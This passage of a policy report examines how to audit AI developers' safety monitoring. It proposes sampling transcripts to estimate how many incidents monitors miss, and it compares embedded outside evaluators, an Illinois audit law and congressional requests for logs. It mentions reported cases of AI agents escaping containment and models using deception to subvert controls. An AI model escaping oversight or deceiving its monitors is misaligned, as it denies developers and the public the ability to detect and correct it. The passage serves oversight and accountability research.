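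AI developers seem to have no equivalent. A developer could run the review through its lawyers to make the findings legally privileged, but then outside evaluators might not see them. At Anthropic, for example, METR cannot see privileged information. Illinois's new AI safety law offers narrower protection. In the version still under consideration, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts audit work papers and unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests. This exemption does not stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy.

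Lawmakers could protect the reviewers' notes and judgements but leave the transcripts, the register and the final rate open to courts and regulators. Victims would lose none of the original evidence. Critics could reasonably object that a company should not be able to keep secret its own analysis of harm it did to outsiders. Hospitals received this protection because lawmakers thought confidential analysis would make care safer, and AI developers would have to make a similar case.

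Avoiding a review also carries legal risk. The California complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and of misleading the public about its monitoring. A company would find such accusations harder to answer if it had never checked what its monitors missed.

### Who should carry out the review

A developer's own audit team could start soonest and would have the fullest access, including to customer data and staff messages. But its managers benefit from a high capture rate, and outsiders could not check the result. Preparing material for outsiders also seems to make a search more thorough, since Anthropic was assembling material for METR when it discovered the transcripts it had missed.

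Outside evaluators began to receive more access in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the assessors' terms. Two of the assessors have also described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

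| Evaluator and developer | What it may examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | Six staff; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning exercise, including failures that tests and monitors missed | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
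| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, including during internal use | Six staff for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of model alignment | On site for six weeks |

Goodfire, the fourth assessor at OpenAI, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to the design, because METR will have transcripts and monitoring records and can look for what the monitors missed. It could read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but the first phase covers a single training exercise. To calculate a capture rate, METR would also need the incident register. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive. The list includes monitoring systems, source code, training data and conversations with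 staff, but does not mention the register.

Access to staff matters too. Sydney Von Arx founded the Nightingale group, which traced the German wiki activity. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

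An evaluator can estimate a capture rate without reading engineers' Slack messages, but would find it hard to explain the rate without them. The messages could show whether nobody noticed an event or somebody noticed it and never reported it. According to Blumenthal, an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. If an evaluator found such incidents missing from the register, they would need to know who had seen them.

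The right to publish also affects how far outsiders can trust the result. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with less access to Anthropic, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A developer and its evaluator could agree before the review to publish the capture rate, its range and the sample sizes whatever the results, since publishing them would not reveal trade secrets.

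Embedded evaluation is voluntary, and developers choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

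From 2028, Illinois's AI safety law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls and their compliance with the law, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The earlier text of the bill bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It also lets the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

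An Illinois auditor could sample transcripts to test whether a developer's controls find incidents, but the bill does not require an estimate of how many they miss. The bill also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to subvert controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Most of the cases from 2026 would probably fall outside that definition, so an auditor who counted only critical incidents might find none to match to the register.

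A public body could set a broader definition and use one team of reviewers for every developer, which would make the rates easier to compare. The body would need legal powers to obtain the records. Most hospitals answered the federal inspectors, but members of Congress have had less success with OpenAI. Casar asked for the logs of the July incident, and OpenAI referred him to its existing reports and presentations. Blumenthal asked for a list of all incidents in which agents escaped containment, and asked whether METR and Redwood had unrestricted logs for the whole period. Even a complete list would only repeat what was in the register and would omit events that nobody had noticed.

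Subpoenas may not be enough either. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Reuters reports that some US legislators want to require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. Such a law would support an estimate of underreporting only if it gave auditors the full list of runs, the transcripts and a dated copy of the register.

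A public body would also need a separate sample of thousands of runs from each large AI developer, because there are only a handful of them and one could account for most of the runs. The hospital inspectors didn't need separate samples because they wanted only a national rate.

The three kinds of reviewer could also share the work. The developer's staff would prepare the list of runs and hand over the frozen register, an outside evaluator would draw the sample and judge the events, and a public body would check that the list was complete. The developer should not know which runs the evaluator will draw until it has handed over the list and the register, because otherwise it could report any awkward events in those runs beforehand.
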